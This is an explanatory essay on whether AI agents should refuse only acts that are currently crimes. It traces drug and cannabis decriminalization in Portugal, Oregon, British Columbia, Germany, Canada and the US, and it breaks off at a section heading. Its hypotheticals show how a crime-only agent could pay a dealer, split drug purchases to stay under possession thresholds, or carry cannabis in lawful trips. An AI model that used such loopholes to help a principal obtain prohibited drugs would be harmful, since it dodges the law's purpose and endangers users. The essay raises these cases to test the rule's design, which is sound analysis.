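# Criminalization, decriminalization, and whether AI agents should refuse only what is currently a crime

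## What is a crime-only rule for AI agents, and how can conduct change category?

Criminal law is the body of rules under which a state prosecutes and punishes people. Many rules fall outside it. In many countries, a firm that breaches a contract or a driver who overstays in a parking bay commits no crime, though the firm may owe damages and the driver a penalty. Legislatures also change what counts as a crime. Criminalization makes conduct a crime when it was previously lawful or only a civil or administrative wrong. Decriminalization removes the criminal penalty, but the conduct may still be prohibited. Legalization makes the conduct lawful, usually within regulated limits.

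The boundary of the criminal law has a new use in the design of AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks on a computer for a person or organisation, called the principal. An agent can send messages, move money and change records. A principal may order an act that would be illegal if a person did it, so whoever builds the agent has to decide which orders it will refuse. One simple rule is to refuse whatever is currently a crime. How stable this rule is depends on how often, and in what ways, conduct enters and leaves the criminal law.

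### The law-following AI proposal

A crime-only rule, under which an AI agent refuses only what is currently a crime, is a narrow version of a broader idea. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them. Such an agent is loyal to its principal, but only within the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is also loyal but treats the law as a set of risks to manage. A henchman would still obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid police attention, but it would break a law whenever doing so served the principal on balance.

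In a later restatement in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) include illegal means to a lawful end, as well as illegal orders, in what the agent must refuse. Suppose a principal makes a lawful request for a competitor's price list. An agent could get it by writing to the competitor or by breaking into the competitor's server. The law-following agent has to rule out the break-in without being told to.

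Earlier writers on computers and law mostly imagined that engineers would pick a small number of legal rules, translate them into formal code and install them before the system went into use. Scholars who discussed this approach tended to be sceptical of it, because statutes are full of open-textured words that are hard to translate into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have removed the need for translation, since a model can read a statute as the legislature wrote it. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, reason about it, keep up with changes to it, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They therefore ask for agents that follow the law in general, and reject a list of hard-coded commands, even one that somebody updates from time to time. Such a list would be wrong between a change in the law and the next update.

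They also prefer law to a developer's own ethical code because such a code reflects the views of the few people who wrote it. Law in a democracy comes from elected legislatures, has sources that nearly everyone recognises, and has courts to settle disputes about its meaning.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose a crime-only rule. They consider central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass) much more important for an agent to obey than niche areas, but they are uncertain about the full set. Question 2 of their research agenda is which laws such an agent should have to follow. They comment briefly that avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking, that obeying literally every law may be too burdensome, and that legislatures will probably need to write new laws for agents. They are also open to an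 agent sometimes taking actions that may turn out to be illegal. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version for a general audience, describes a core set of prohibitions that includes constitutional and criminal law, but it also leaves open what else belongs in the set. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, leave the set open too, and treat the choice of areas of law as one of several design decisions, alongside jurisdiction and method of interpretation.

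### The crime-only rule

One way to fill that gap is a crime-only rule, which requires the agent to refuse crimes but not breaches that are only civil or administrative. Many acts, such as taking another person's car, are both crimes and civil wrongs, and the agent must refuse these too. The rule sets a minimum, so a developer may still train the agent to decline other things. Kolt and colleagues similarly describe legal compliance in general as a "lower bound".

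A crime-only rule is an understandable starting point because criminal law appears in every version of the proposal's core set, is smaller than the whole law, and covers most of the conduct that people fear from a lawless agent. The rule would stop the crimes in both scenarios that O'Keefe and colleagues invent. In one, an agent working for a gang of cybercriminals extorts a teenager's cryptocurrency gains. In the other, a team of military agents kills a presidential candidate on the incumbent's secret order.

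The rule also leaves out many legal violations that aren't crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent using a computer can commit torts, breaches of contract, civil violations of public law and even violations of international law. A government search can violate the Constitution without anyone committing a crime, and they think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government work.

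An AI system cannot currently commit a crime, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI systems are not persons. A crime-only rule therefore has to define "is a crime" carefully. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, describes two solutions. Legislators could impose real legal duties on agents, which he prefers, or everyone could use a fiction and call an agent's act illegal if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The fiction is easier to adopt because it requires no new kind of legal actor. It becomes difficult to apply when the agent does things no human could do, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of itself. It also fails for any future crime that applies only to AI systems, because no human could commit it.

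A crime-only rule stated in today's terms can hardly avoid the fiction of treating the agent as a human. The agent must refuse an act that would be a crime if a human did it in the same situation and with the required state of mind. The state-of-mind condition brings in a difficulty from criminal law, where the same act can be theft or an honest mistake depending on intent. O'Keefe and colleagues list the treatment of mental states as another open question. The test should also apply to the act regardless of the chance of prosecution. In the assassination scenario, a president might be immune from prosecution for giving the order, but the killing would still be murder.

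### How California and New York use crimes to describe AI conduct

Two American states have already written the same fiction into statute. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, both regulate the developers of frontier models, meaning the most heavily trained general-purpose AI models. Both use the term "catastrophic risk". As an analysis for the California State Assembly and the amending bill in the New York State Legislature set it out, the term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

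- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's earlier definition was wider. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covered any conduct with limited human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also referred to crimes in general. Under a general reference to crimes, each new offence that meets the test widens the definition and each repeal narrows it, without any amendment to the AI statute. A list of four named crimes is more stable. It still depends on what counts as theft or assault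 at the time, but legislatures seldom decriminalise the core of those offences.

These statutes lend only modest support to a crime-only rule. Neither definition requires an agent to refuse anything. The legislators used crimes to help define a kind of disaster that developers must plan for and report, and a standard for incidents with more than 50 casualties gives little guidance on whether an agent should falsify one invoice for its principal. The RAISE Act's own sanctions are civil. The attorney general may sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An agent under a crime-only rule could therefore help its developer violate the RAISE Act if the violation involved no separate crime.

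### Crimes, civil wrongs and administrative offences

The usual differences between the three categories are these, with the standards of proof as courts in common-law countries state them.

| | Who brings the case | Standard of proof | Typical sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | A public prosecutor, in most cases | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or a fine, with a criminal conviction |
| Civil wrong | The person harmed, or sometimes a public body | More likely than not | Damages, a court order to stop, sometimes a civil penalty |
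| Administrative offence | An authority, which often decides the case itself, subject to appeal | Varies by country, often lower than for a crime | A fine or loss of a licence, without a criminal conviction |

Real statutes do not always fit one row. Under the RAISE Act, a public official brings the action for a penalty, as in a prosecution, but the action is civil, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue over a violation. This ambiguity does not affect a crime-only rule, which treats every row except the first the same way.

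Even the first row can be contested. Germany moved minor traffic offences out of its criminal law and into a code of administrative offences at the end of the 1960s. In 1984, in *Öztürk v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a fine for careless driving under that code was still a "criminal" matter for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. A driver could therefore face a criminal charge under the European Convention on Human Rights without committing a crime under German law. To be usable, the crime-only rule has to follow the label in the domestic statute, so a legislature can change what the agent refuses by changing the label, even if the conduct and the harm stay the same.

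### The possible movements

Conduct can move between the categories in several directions, and each has happened.

- Crime to administrative offence: in 2001 Portugal replaced the criminal penalty for possessing small amounts of drugs for personal use with an administrative one.
- Crime to civil wrong: England and Wales abolished the crime of defamatory libel in 2010, and a person whose reputation suffers can still sue.
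- Crime to lawful: in 1967 England and Wales ended criminal liability for sex in private between two consenting men aged 21 or over.
- Civil wrong to crime: squatting in a residential building in England and Wales was ordinarily only a trespass until 2012, when Parliament made it an offence.
- Lawful to crime: in 2023 the United Kingdom made it a crime to possess nitrous oxide for its intoxicating effect.
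- Back again: Oregon ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs in 2021 and restored them in 2024.

The libel example is typical of how conduct leaves the criminal law. Libel was already both a crime and a civil wrong, so when Parliament repealed the offence, the civil claim remained. The legal status of conduct after decriminalization thus depends on which other prohibitions already covered it, and an agent cannot learn that from the repeal alone.

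Several of the changes also split one kind of conduct into criminal and lawful forms. The new squatting offence did not cover commercial buildings. Possessing nitrous oxide for use in a hospital or a kitchen stayed lawful, so whether possession is a crime depends on the holder's purpose. To apply a rule about crimes, an agent needs the facts that determine whether the statute applies, which may include a quantity, a place or an intention that the principal has not mentioned.

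An agent under a crime-only rule stops refusing in each of the first three cases on the list, whether the legislature has decided that the conduct is harmless or has kept the prohibition and chosen a milder penalty. An agent that followed the whole law would change its behaviour only in the third case.

### Fixed and moving reference

The remaining ambiguity in the rule is the word "currently." It could be a fixed reference to the law on one date, regardless of later changes, or a moving reference to the law at the time someone applies the rule.

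In a hypothetical case, a ticket reseller tells its agent on 30 June, and again on 1 July, to buy 200 concert tickets through 50 accounts, although the seller allows four per customer. On 30 June this only breaches the seller's terms, but a statute that takes effect on 1 July makes it a crime. An agent whose crime-only rule is fixed to the law of 1 January buys the tickets both times, and the second purchase is a crime. An agent whose rule follows current law buys them on 30 June and refuses on 1 July. If the legislature later repeals the statute, this second agent will buy the tickets again when asked. An agent whose rule is fixed to a date when the statute was in force will still refuse, even though the conduct is no longer criminal.

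The date of the instruction can also differ from the date of the act. If the reseller gives the order on 30 June for tickets that go on sale the next morning, an agent that checks the law only when it receives the order will commit the crime. The agent has to check the law when it acts, and more than once during a long task.

O'Keefe and colleagues reject a hard-coded list, which would stay fixed between updates. Their own proposal implies a reference that changes with the law, since they expect agents to track changes in statutes and case law. Kolt and colleagues suggest one way to build it, with a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's law that the system consults while it works.

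Even with a moving reference, a crime-only rule changes what an agent refuses only when the criminal law changes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Suppose such a developer tells its agent to release a new frontier model without the report, once on 31 December 2026 and again on 1 January 2027. Under New York law, only the second release is a violation, and the sanction is a civil penalty. An agent that follows all current law refuses the second order, while an agent with a crime-only rule carries out both, whether its reference is fixed or moving.

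## What happened when possession of drugs stopped being a crime and became one again?

Portugal, the US state of Oregon and the Canadian province of British Columbia each removed criminal penalties for possessing drugs for personal use but kept them for dealing. Each later restored some or all of the penalties for possession. Possession remained prohibited throughout in Portugal and Oregon, but an AI agent that refuses only what is currently a crime would have stopped refusing to help with it and later started refusing again.

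### Portugal's ten-day limit

Until 2001, drug use in Portugal was a crime under Article 40 of Decree-Law 15/93, the country's main drug statute, punishable by up to three months in prison, or up to a year for a larger quantity. Law 30/2000 replaced this crime with an administrative offence. *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* (Rêgo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) describes the new offence as covering the use, purchase and possession of every illegal drug, up to the amount an average person would use in ten days. A 1996 ordinance sets the amount for each substance.

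Police officers who find someone with drugs under the limit report that person to a commission for the dissuasion of drug addiction. The commissions answer to the Ministry of Health, and most of their staff have a background in psychology or social work. The user has to appear before the commission, which decides whether they are dependent on drugs and can then suspend the case, impose a sanction or acquit. Quintas and Rêgo (2024) count about 6,000 decisions a year. The commissions suspend the sanction in 84% of them, and most of the rest are fines for non-dependent users who did not comply with what the commission proposed.

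The milder system also reaches more people. Rêgo and colleagues report an average of 1,500 cases a year between 1993 and 2000, when use was a crime, and 4,700 a year between 2001 and 2014.

Much of what drug users do remained a crime under Decree-Law 15/93. Growing even one cannabis plant for personal use is still a crime. Giving drugs to a friend, or selling small amounts to pay for one's own use, can lead to a trafficking charge.

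Law 30/2000 set the ten-day limit and repealed the old crime of drug use, except for cultivation, but it provided no sanction for users who held more than ten days' supply. Read literally, it punished a person who held nine days' supply for personal use but not a person who held twelve days' supply for the same purpose.

The Supreme Court of Justice closed the gap in 2008. It reasoned that parliament had meant to decriminalise only the less serious cases, so the old Article 40 still applied to possession above the limit, with a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine. Rêgo and colleagues think the court went beyond interpreting the law and did the legislature's work, but the Constitutional Court accepted the ruling in 2014. Before 2008, courts had convicted almost nobody of drug use except for cultivation. In 2019, about 790 of the 1,883 people convicted under the drug law (42%) were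 convicted of drug use, and about 99% of the convictions cited the ruling.

Parliament responded with Law 55/2023, published in September 2023. Possession for personal use is now an administrative offence whatever the quantity. Having more than ten days' supply counts as an indication that the drugs may not be for personal use, but if they are for personal use, the prosecutor or judge must drop the case or acquit and send the person to a commission. The law firm PLMJ, in *Change to the Anti-Drugs Law*, interprets this to mean that the police must prove dealing. Quintas and Rêgo say the wording on quantity could be confusing and leave open whether convictions will fall.

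In Portugal, possessing twelve days' supply of a drug for personal use was a crime until 2001. From then until 2008, someone who did so had a good argument that no sanction applied. A ruling in 2008 made it a crime again, and since 2023 it has been an administrative offence. The 2008 change matters most for the design of an agent because the ruling left the text of the statute unchanged. An agent that read only legislation would have missed that possession had become a crime again.

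### Oregon's Measure 110 and its reversal

Oregon's voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020 with over 58% of the vote, and it took effect on 1 February 2021. The measure changed possession of a small amount, such as less than 1 gram of heroin or less than 2 grams of cocaine or methamphetamine, from a misdemeanour (a less serious crime than a felony) to a "Class E violation". The fine was at most $100, and the state waived it if the person completed a health assessment within 45 days. The measure also reduced possession of larger amounts from a felony to a misdemeanour in most cases. Making and selling drugs remained crimes. KTVZ's *Drug decriminalization Measure 110 becomes law Monday*, a local news report, stressed that the measure did not make possession legal.

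The measure also set aside hundreds of millions of dollars in cannabis tax for addiction services, but most of it reached providers only after August 2022, a year and a half after decriminalization began. Meanwhile fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, spread through the state, and fatal overdoses in 2021 were about 50% higher than in 2020. Police officials complained that they could do little about drug use in public. By April 2023, 63% of voters wanted criminal penalties back, according to a poll cited by OPB (2023), Oregon's public broadcaster. Business and political leaders then filed initiatives to put a rollback on the November 2024 ballot, and KGW, a Portland television station, reported that legislators acted under that threat.

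House Bill 4002 passed the House by 51 votes to 7 and the Senate by 21 to 8. The governor signed it on 1 April 2024, and possession of a small amount became a misdemeanour again on 1 September. Press reports, including *Oregon law rolling back drug decriminalization takes effect* (Rush, 2024), gave the penalty as up to six months in jail. But according to slides from the Oregon Legislature, the normal sentence is 18 months of probation with no jail at the start. A breach of probation can bring up to 30 days in jail, and the full 180 days applies if the court revokes probation, or if the defendant asks for jail instead and the court agrees.

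The bill also encouraged but did not require counties to set up "deflection" programmes, which send people to treatment instead of court. When the law took effect, 28 of the 36 counties had applied for grants. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, planned to exclude anyone facing another charge, while other counties would accept people also suspected of trespass. Someone caught with a gram of heroin could therefore be sent to treatment in one county but prosecuted in another, although possession was a crime in both.

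A three-year project at Portland State University casts doubt on part of the case for the reversal. Henderson, Campbell and Renauer examined arrests, charges, convictions and crime before and after Measure 110, and interviewed police officers, prosecutors and court staff. According to the university's *PSU Researchers Release Final Report in Landmark Project*, they found little evidence that the measure caused the rise in crime or overdose deaths, and attributed the rise in deaths mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic and fentanyl. Misdemeanour possession charges peaked at 600 to 700 a month in 2019 and levelled off below 200 by 2024. The share of possession charges that ended in conviction rose from 35% to nearly 65%, perhaps because the remaining cases involved larger quantities.

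The team's earlier report, which Botkin (2024) covered in *A Portland State University study upends assumptions about Measure 110 impacts*, also undercut the idea that Measure 110 had made police passive. Stops were already falling in 2019 and early 2020. Arrests had never reached most users. In 2016, when possession was still a crime, police arrested about 23,000 people for it, equal to 7% of Oregonians with a drug addiction.

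### British Columbia's exemption

Criminal drug law in Canada is federal, so British Columbia could not repeal it and instead asked the federal health department for an exemption from the possession offence in the Controlled Drugs and Substances Act. From 31 January 2023, the exemption allowed adults in the province to possess up to 2.5 grams in total of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine and MDMA. Selling remained a crime, but adults who stayed under the limit did not face even a fine, so within its limits the exemption went further than the laws of Portugal or Oregon.

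After complaints about drug use in parks, hospitals and on public transport, the province asked for a narrower exemption. From 7 May 2024 it covered private homes, places where homeless people were lawfully sheltering, and certain health services such as overdose prevention sites. Having 2 grams of cocaine was then an offence in the street but not at home. In September 2024, *Drug decriminalization did not increase overdose deaths, analysis shows* (Dellplain, 2024) described Canadian policymakers as backtracking. The province did not seek a renewal, and the exemption expired on 31 January 2026.

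The wording of the possession offence did not change in those three years, so an agent that read only the statute would have got the answer wrong, as with the Portuguese ruling of 2008.

### Did overdose deaths change when the law did?

If removing the criminal penalty made drug possession more or less deadly, a change in the criminal law might be evidence about harm that an AI agent should respond to. Oregon is the best-studied case, and researchers disagree about the effect there.

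In *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, Spencer (2022) used the synthetic control method to compare Oregon with a weighted mix of other states. Spencer chose the weights so that the mix's overdose deaths matched Oregon's before decriminalization. The gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect, which was 181 additional deaths between February and December 2021, an increase of 23%.

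Joshi, Rivera and colleagues used the same method in 2023, in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose*, and reported no evidence that the law change was associated with fatal overdoses. They built their artificial Oregon from twelve states, with Montana weighted most heavily, and followed deaths until March 2022. Oregon averaged 0.268 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than its artificial counterpart. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis for the 48 other states and the District of Columbia in the pool, as if each had changed its law. Twelve of the 49 had a gap at least as large, relative to how closely their artificial versions had matched them beforehand, so the result was not statistically significant.

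The two findings are closer than they seem. Joshi and colleagues' estimate of 0.268 per 100,000 is roughly 11 extra deaths a month in a state of about 4.2 million people, compared with about 16 in Spencer's estimate. Joshi and colleagues could not rule out chance, but that does not show there was no effect.

Neither study fully accounted for the timing of fentanyl's arrival. Fentanyl reached the eastern states first and moved west over several years. In *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the share of drug samples sent by police to forensic laboratories that contained fentanyl or a related substance, and found when each state's share jumped most sharply. The earliest jumps in New England came in the second half of 2014. Oregon's came in the first half of 2021, the same half-year that Measure 110 took effect.

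They used half-yearly data from 2008 to 2022 to estimate what Oregon's death rate would have been without the measure. Before they adjusted for fentanyl, the actual rate was higher than this estimate by 1.83 deaths per 100,000 people per half-year, a clearly significant difference. After the adjustment, it was 0.51 lower, which was not significant, and the uncertainty ranged from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over the two years. When they added fentanyl to Spencer's model, its estimated effect fell by almost two thirds and was no longer significant.

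Washington State provides a partial test of whether decriminalization drives overdoses. Its supreme court struck down the state's drug possession law in February 2021, and a new law making possession a misdemeanour took effect that July. Zoorob and colleagues found that overdose deaths rose faster after possession became a crime again. Del Pozo, a member of the team, told Scientific American that overdoses should have levelled off then if decriminalization had been driving them.

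The strongest challenge to this work is *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses* (Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa, 2026), a working paper that follows deaths through 2023. They estimate about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington over three years. They also argue that the fentanyl measure may be faulty, because police who stop arresting people for possession send in fewer samples of other drugs. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 samples, 20 of which contain fentanyl. If the police then send 50 fewer samples of methamphetamine and cocaine, the fentanyl share doubles from 20% to 40% with no more fentanyl on the street. Adjusting for that share would then remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

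City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece by an opponent of decriminalization, reports that the working paper still found an increase in deaths when it used other measures, such as fentanyl reports per person. It also found an increase with Zoorob and colleagues' preferred method once Hall and colleagues added another year of data. But such measures also depend on policing, because fentanyl reports per person can fall when officers make fewer arrests. Zoorob and colleagues had chosen a share partly to reduce the effect of differences in enforcement between states.

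Another dispute is whether decriminalization drew fentanyl into Oregon. If it did, adjusting for fentanyl would hide a real harm of the policy. Zoorob and colleagues reply that all four neighbouring states had a fentanyl surge at about the same time. According to City Journal, Hall and colleagues found no comparable rise in deaths in California, Nevada or Idaho, which would be surprising if fentanyl's arrival on the West Coast were the whole explanation.

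Gilmour, Dhungel and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA*. They find that Oregon's opioid deaths began rising in December 2019, 14 months before the measure took effect, and that Oregon did not differ significantly from its neighbours. The policy could still have contributed to the rise later, and Washington is an imperfect comparison because it had no valid possession offence for part of 2021.

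The question is still open in late 2026. The finding of no effect relies heavily on a measure that changes in policing may distort, and the finding of a large effect comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Even the larger estimate is poor evidence that the category of the offence matters in itself, because possession was a crime in Washington for most of the three years in which Hall and colleagues count excess deaths. They also found that arrests dropped sharply in both states, which is a more plausible cause of the deaths than the change in category.

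The evidence from Portugal is also inconclusive. Surveys put the share of adults who had ever used an illegal drug at 7.8% in 2001, 12.0% in 2007, 9.6% in 2012 and 11.6% in 2016–17, which is low by European standards. Rêgo and colleagues warn against attributing such trends to the law alone, because treatment and harm-reduction services changed as well.

### What a crime-only agent would have done

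The table compares a crime-only agent with one that follows the whole law, and covers only the offence of possessing drugs for personal use, which the principal wants help with. For Oregon it uses state law. Possession was a federal crime there throughout, so an agent that also counted federal crimes would have kept refusing.

| Place and date | Status of the possession | Crime-only agent | Agent that follows the whole law |
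|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, half a gram of heroin, January 2021 | Misdemeanour | Refuses | Refuses |
| Oregon, same amount, March 2021 | Violation, fine of up to $100 | Need not refuse | Refuses |
| Oregon, same amount, October 2024 | Misdemeanour | Refuses | Refuses |
| Portugal, twelve days' supply, 2007 | No sanction in the text of the law | Need not refuse, on that text | Unclear |
| Portugal, same amount, 2010 | Crime, by court ruling | Refuses | Refuses |
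| Portugal, same amount, 2024 | Administrative offence | Need not refuse | Refuses |
| British Columbia, 2 grams of cocaine in the street, June 2023 | Exempt | Need not refuse | Need not refuse |
| British Columbia, same amount and place, June 2024 | Crime | Refuses | Refuses |

The timing would have been especially bad in Oregon. By Zoorob and colleagues' dating, the agent would have become free to help in the same half-year that fentanyl took over the local supply and an average purchase became more likely to kill the buyer. This is true whichever side is right about the overall effect of Measure 110. Voters ended the criminal penalty for reasons such as getting more people into treatment, not because they had decided the drugs were safer.

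A defender of the crime-only rule could answer that the agent should follow the voters. They chose to treat possession as a minor matter, and an agent that kept refusing would be enforcing a norm more strictly than the state did. But the voters kept the prohibition and changed what officials should do to a person caught with drugs. That choice does not determine whether an agent should help someone obtain them.

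Buying drugs is more complicated than holding them, because a purchase also involves a seller. Suppose a principal in Portland in March 2021 tells an agent to find someone selling half a gram of heroin for the principal's own use, agree a price, pay and organise the handover. The principal's possession would be a violation. The seller's delivery would be a crime, as it was before Measure 110 and is now. Whether a crime-only agent must refuse depends on whether its own conduct counts as part of the possession or part of the delivery.

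The law often treats the buyer's act separately from the seller's. In *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a man who phoned a dealer to buy cocaine for himself had not committed the federal felony of using a phone to facilitate the dealer's crime. An agent that only sends the principal's order could claim to be in the same position as the buyer. A human go-between has less protection, because someone who finds the seller, passes on the money and arranges the delivery may well have helped the seller commit a crime. If the agent also hires a courier to bring the heroin, the case is clearer still, because Oregon's definition of delivery covers a transfer from one person to another whether or not they have an agency relationship.

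A crime-only agent might therefore have had to refuse the purchase all along, because selling the drug was still a crime even while the principal's own offence was only a violation. It would clearly have been free to help only where no seller was involved, for instance if the principal already had the half gram and wanted help planning how to take it across town. Developers who adopt the rule have to decide whether it covers helping with someone else's crime. If it does not, the agent could pay a dealer on the principal's behalf as long as the buyer's side of the deal is not criminal.

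An agent could also have got around the quantity limits. If the principal had asked for 1.2 grams in March 2021, holding it would have been a misdemeanour. An agent that considered only whether the buyer would commit a crime could have ordered 0.6 grams that day and another 0.6 after the principal had used the first. The principal would then have committed two violations but no crime.

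## How can the same cannabis transaction be lawful, a minor offence and a crime?

In Portugal and Oregon, the legal status of drug possession changed from one year to the next. Cannabis possession can have several legal statuses on the same day, depending on how much a person has, where they have it, and which government's law applies. A rule based on what is "currently a crime" must therefore account for these factors as well as the date.

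### Germany's limits by weight

Until 2024, possessing any amount of cannabis without a prescription was a crime in Germany, although prosecutors often dropped cases over small amounts. The Cannabis Act, which took effect on 1 April 2024, lets adults possess limited amounts for their own use. Under sections 34 and 36 of its main part, the Consumer Cannabis Act, possessing more is an administrative offence or a crime, depending on the amount. The limits refer to dried weight.

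| Where the adult has the cannabis | Lawful | Administrative offence | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from home | Up to 25 g | More than 25 g, up to 30 g | More than 30 g |
| At home | Up to 50 g | More than 50 g, up to 60 g | More than 60 g |

The crime carries up to three years in prison or a fine. Adults may also grow three plants at home or join a non-profit growing association, but dealing is still a crime.

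Suppose someone in Berlin is moving to a new flat and asks an agent to plan what goes in the van. Possessing 28 grams of cannabis is lawful in the flat but an administrative offence in the van. An agent that refuses only crimes could put the cannabis on the list, while an agent that follows the whole law would refuse. Keeping 40 grams in the flat is also lawful, but moving them in one trip is a crime, so both agents would refuse. Either agent could suggest two lawful trips with 20 grams each.

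The principal may not know how much the cannabis weighs. Three healthy plants can yield more than 60 grams once dried, so someone who grows only as many plants as the law allows can commit a crime by harvesting them.

An amendment later in 2024 tightened control of the cannabis-growing associations but did not change the gram limits. The act also requires an evaluation. Researchers published a first interim report in September 2025, and the final report is due in April 2028.

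### Canada and Thailand

Canada legalized cannabis nationally on 17 October 2018, and the law is still in force. An expert panel that reviewed it in 2024 proposed adjustments rather than a return to prohibition. Adults may carry up to 30 grams of dried cannabis in public. Police can issue a ticket for 200 Canadian dollars, instead of starting an ordinary prosecution, to an adult carrying more than 30 and up to 50 grams. Someone carrying 35 grams in public could therefore get a ticket in Toronto, but in Berlin would face a charge punishable by up to three years in prison.

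The Canadian ticket is a hard case for a rule that AI agents should refuse only crimes. It resembles a German administrative fine, but paying it results in a conviction under a federal criminal statute, although the courts must keep the record separate. If the rule depends on the legal label, the agent has to refuse.

Canadian federal law lets a household grow four cannabis plants, but Quebec prohibits growing any, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. Provinces cannot make criminal law, and Quebec's penalty is a provincial fine. An agent that refused only crimes could therefore help someone in Montreal set up a grow lamp for one plant, while an agent that refused anything illegal could not.

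In June 2022 Thailand's government took the cannabis plant off its list of narcotics, and thousands of shops opened before parliament had passed a law to regulate them. In June 2025 the health ministry used a law on traditional medicine to restrict sales of cannabis flower to customers with a prescription. Violations carry a penalty of up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 20,000 baht, or both. The plant stayed off the narcotics list, so an agent that checked only that list would have kept selling flower to tourists without a prescription after doing so had become a crime.

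### State legalization and federal prohibition in the United States

National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) reported in October that 24 states and Washington, D.C. had legalized recreational cannabis for adults, and that 40 states and D.C. had legalized medical use. In November, Massachusetts voters rejected a proposal to end legal sales (Hasse, *The Midterms Were Very Good for Legal Weed. Here’s Everything That Changed*, 2026).

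According to High Times' *2026 Election* (2026), that proposal would have banned recreational shops from 2028 but let adults keep up to an ounce (about 28 grams). Possessing between one and two ounces would have carried a $100 civil fine.

States can remove only their own penalties. In 1970 Congress put cannabis, which the federal Controlled Substances Act calls marijuana, in Schedule I, the most strictly controlled of the act's five schedules. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that any activity with marijuana that federal law does not authorise is a federal crime, even in states that have legalized it. Simple possession carries up to a year in prison. An adult with a gram of recreational cannabis in Denver therefore complies with Colorado law but commits a federal crime.

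Federal prosecutors seldom act on this. Since the 2015 budget year, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Recent administrations also have not prioritized prosecuting recreational businesses that comply with state law. The number of people sentenced in federal court for marijuana trafficking fell from 3,381 in the 2016 budget year to 383 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026). But the spending ban limits enforcement without removing criminal liability, so an agent checking whether conduct is a crime should reach the same answer with or without the ban.

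### What rescheduling changed

On 28 April 2026, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), a federal rule from the Drug Enforcement Administration, moved two kinds of marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III, whose drugs have an accepted medical use. These are marijuana in medicines that the federal drug regulator has approved and marijuana covered by a state licence for medical sales. All other marijuana, including everything sold for recreation, stayed in Schedule I.

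The rule did not make medical businesses lawful at once, because growers, distributors and shops have to register with the DEA. Those that applied within 60 days may operate under their state licences while they wait. For patients, a certificate that satisfies state law can now replace a federal prescription, and the Congressional Research Service says the rule appears to allow them to possess medical marijuana on that basis.

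Other consequences depend on how Congress worded each provision. Many penalties name marijuana specifically, without reference to a schedule, so they have not changed. The offence of advertising an illegal sale applies only to Schedule I drugs, so it no longer covers the medical products that moved out of that schedule. A tax rule that denies deductions to businesses trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs has also stopped applying to medical sales. A shop that sells both medical and recreational marijuana can now deduct the costs of its medical sales but not of its recreational sales.

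A separate process could move all marijuana to Schedule III. The hearings took place in June and July, and a DEA judge paused the case in September to consider a critical report on how the government evaluates drugs. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties filed their final briefs in early November. The judge had not yet made a recommendation at that point. Making, selling and possessing recreational marijuana would remain illegal under federal law even after full rescheduling, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis quoted by Marijuana Moment, a cannabis news site.

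Opponents have asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to reverse the April rule. Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026) reported a proposed timetable with final briefs due in February 2027.

Federal law is also changing what counts as marijuana. It has treated cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound, as hemp, which is not a controlled substance. In November 2025 Congress voted to count total THC instead, including an acid in the raw plant that becomes THC when heated. A jar of flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 20% of the acid is hemp under the old definition and marijuana under the new one. The April rule gave 12 November 2026 as the starting date, but on 3 November High Times reported that the federal hemp deadline was five weeks away. An agent ordering that jar in late November would need to find out which date was right.

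### A licensed shop in Colorado

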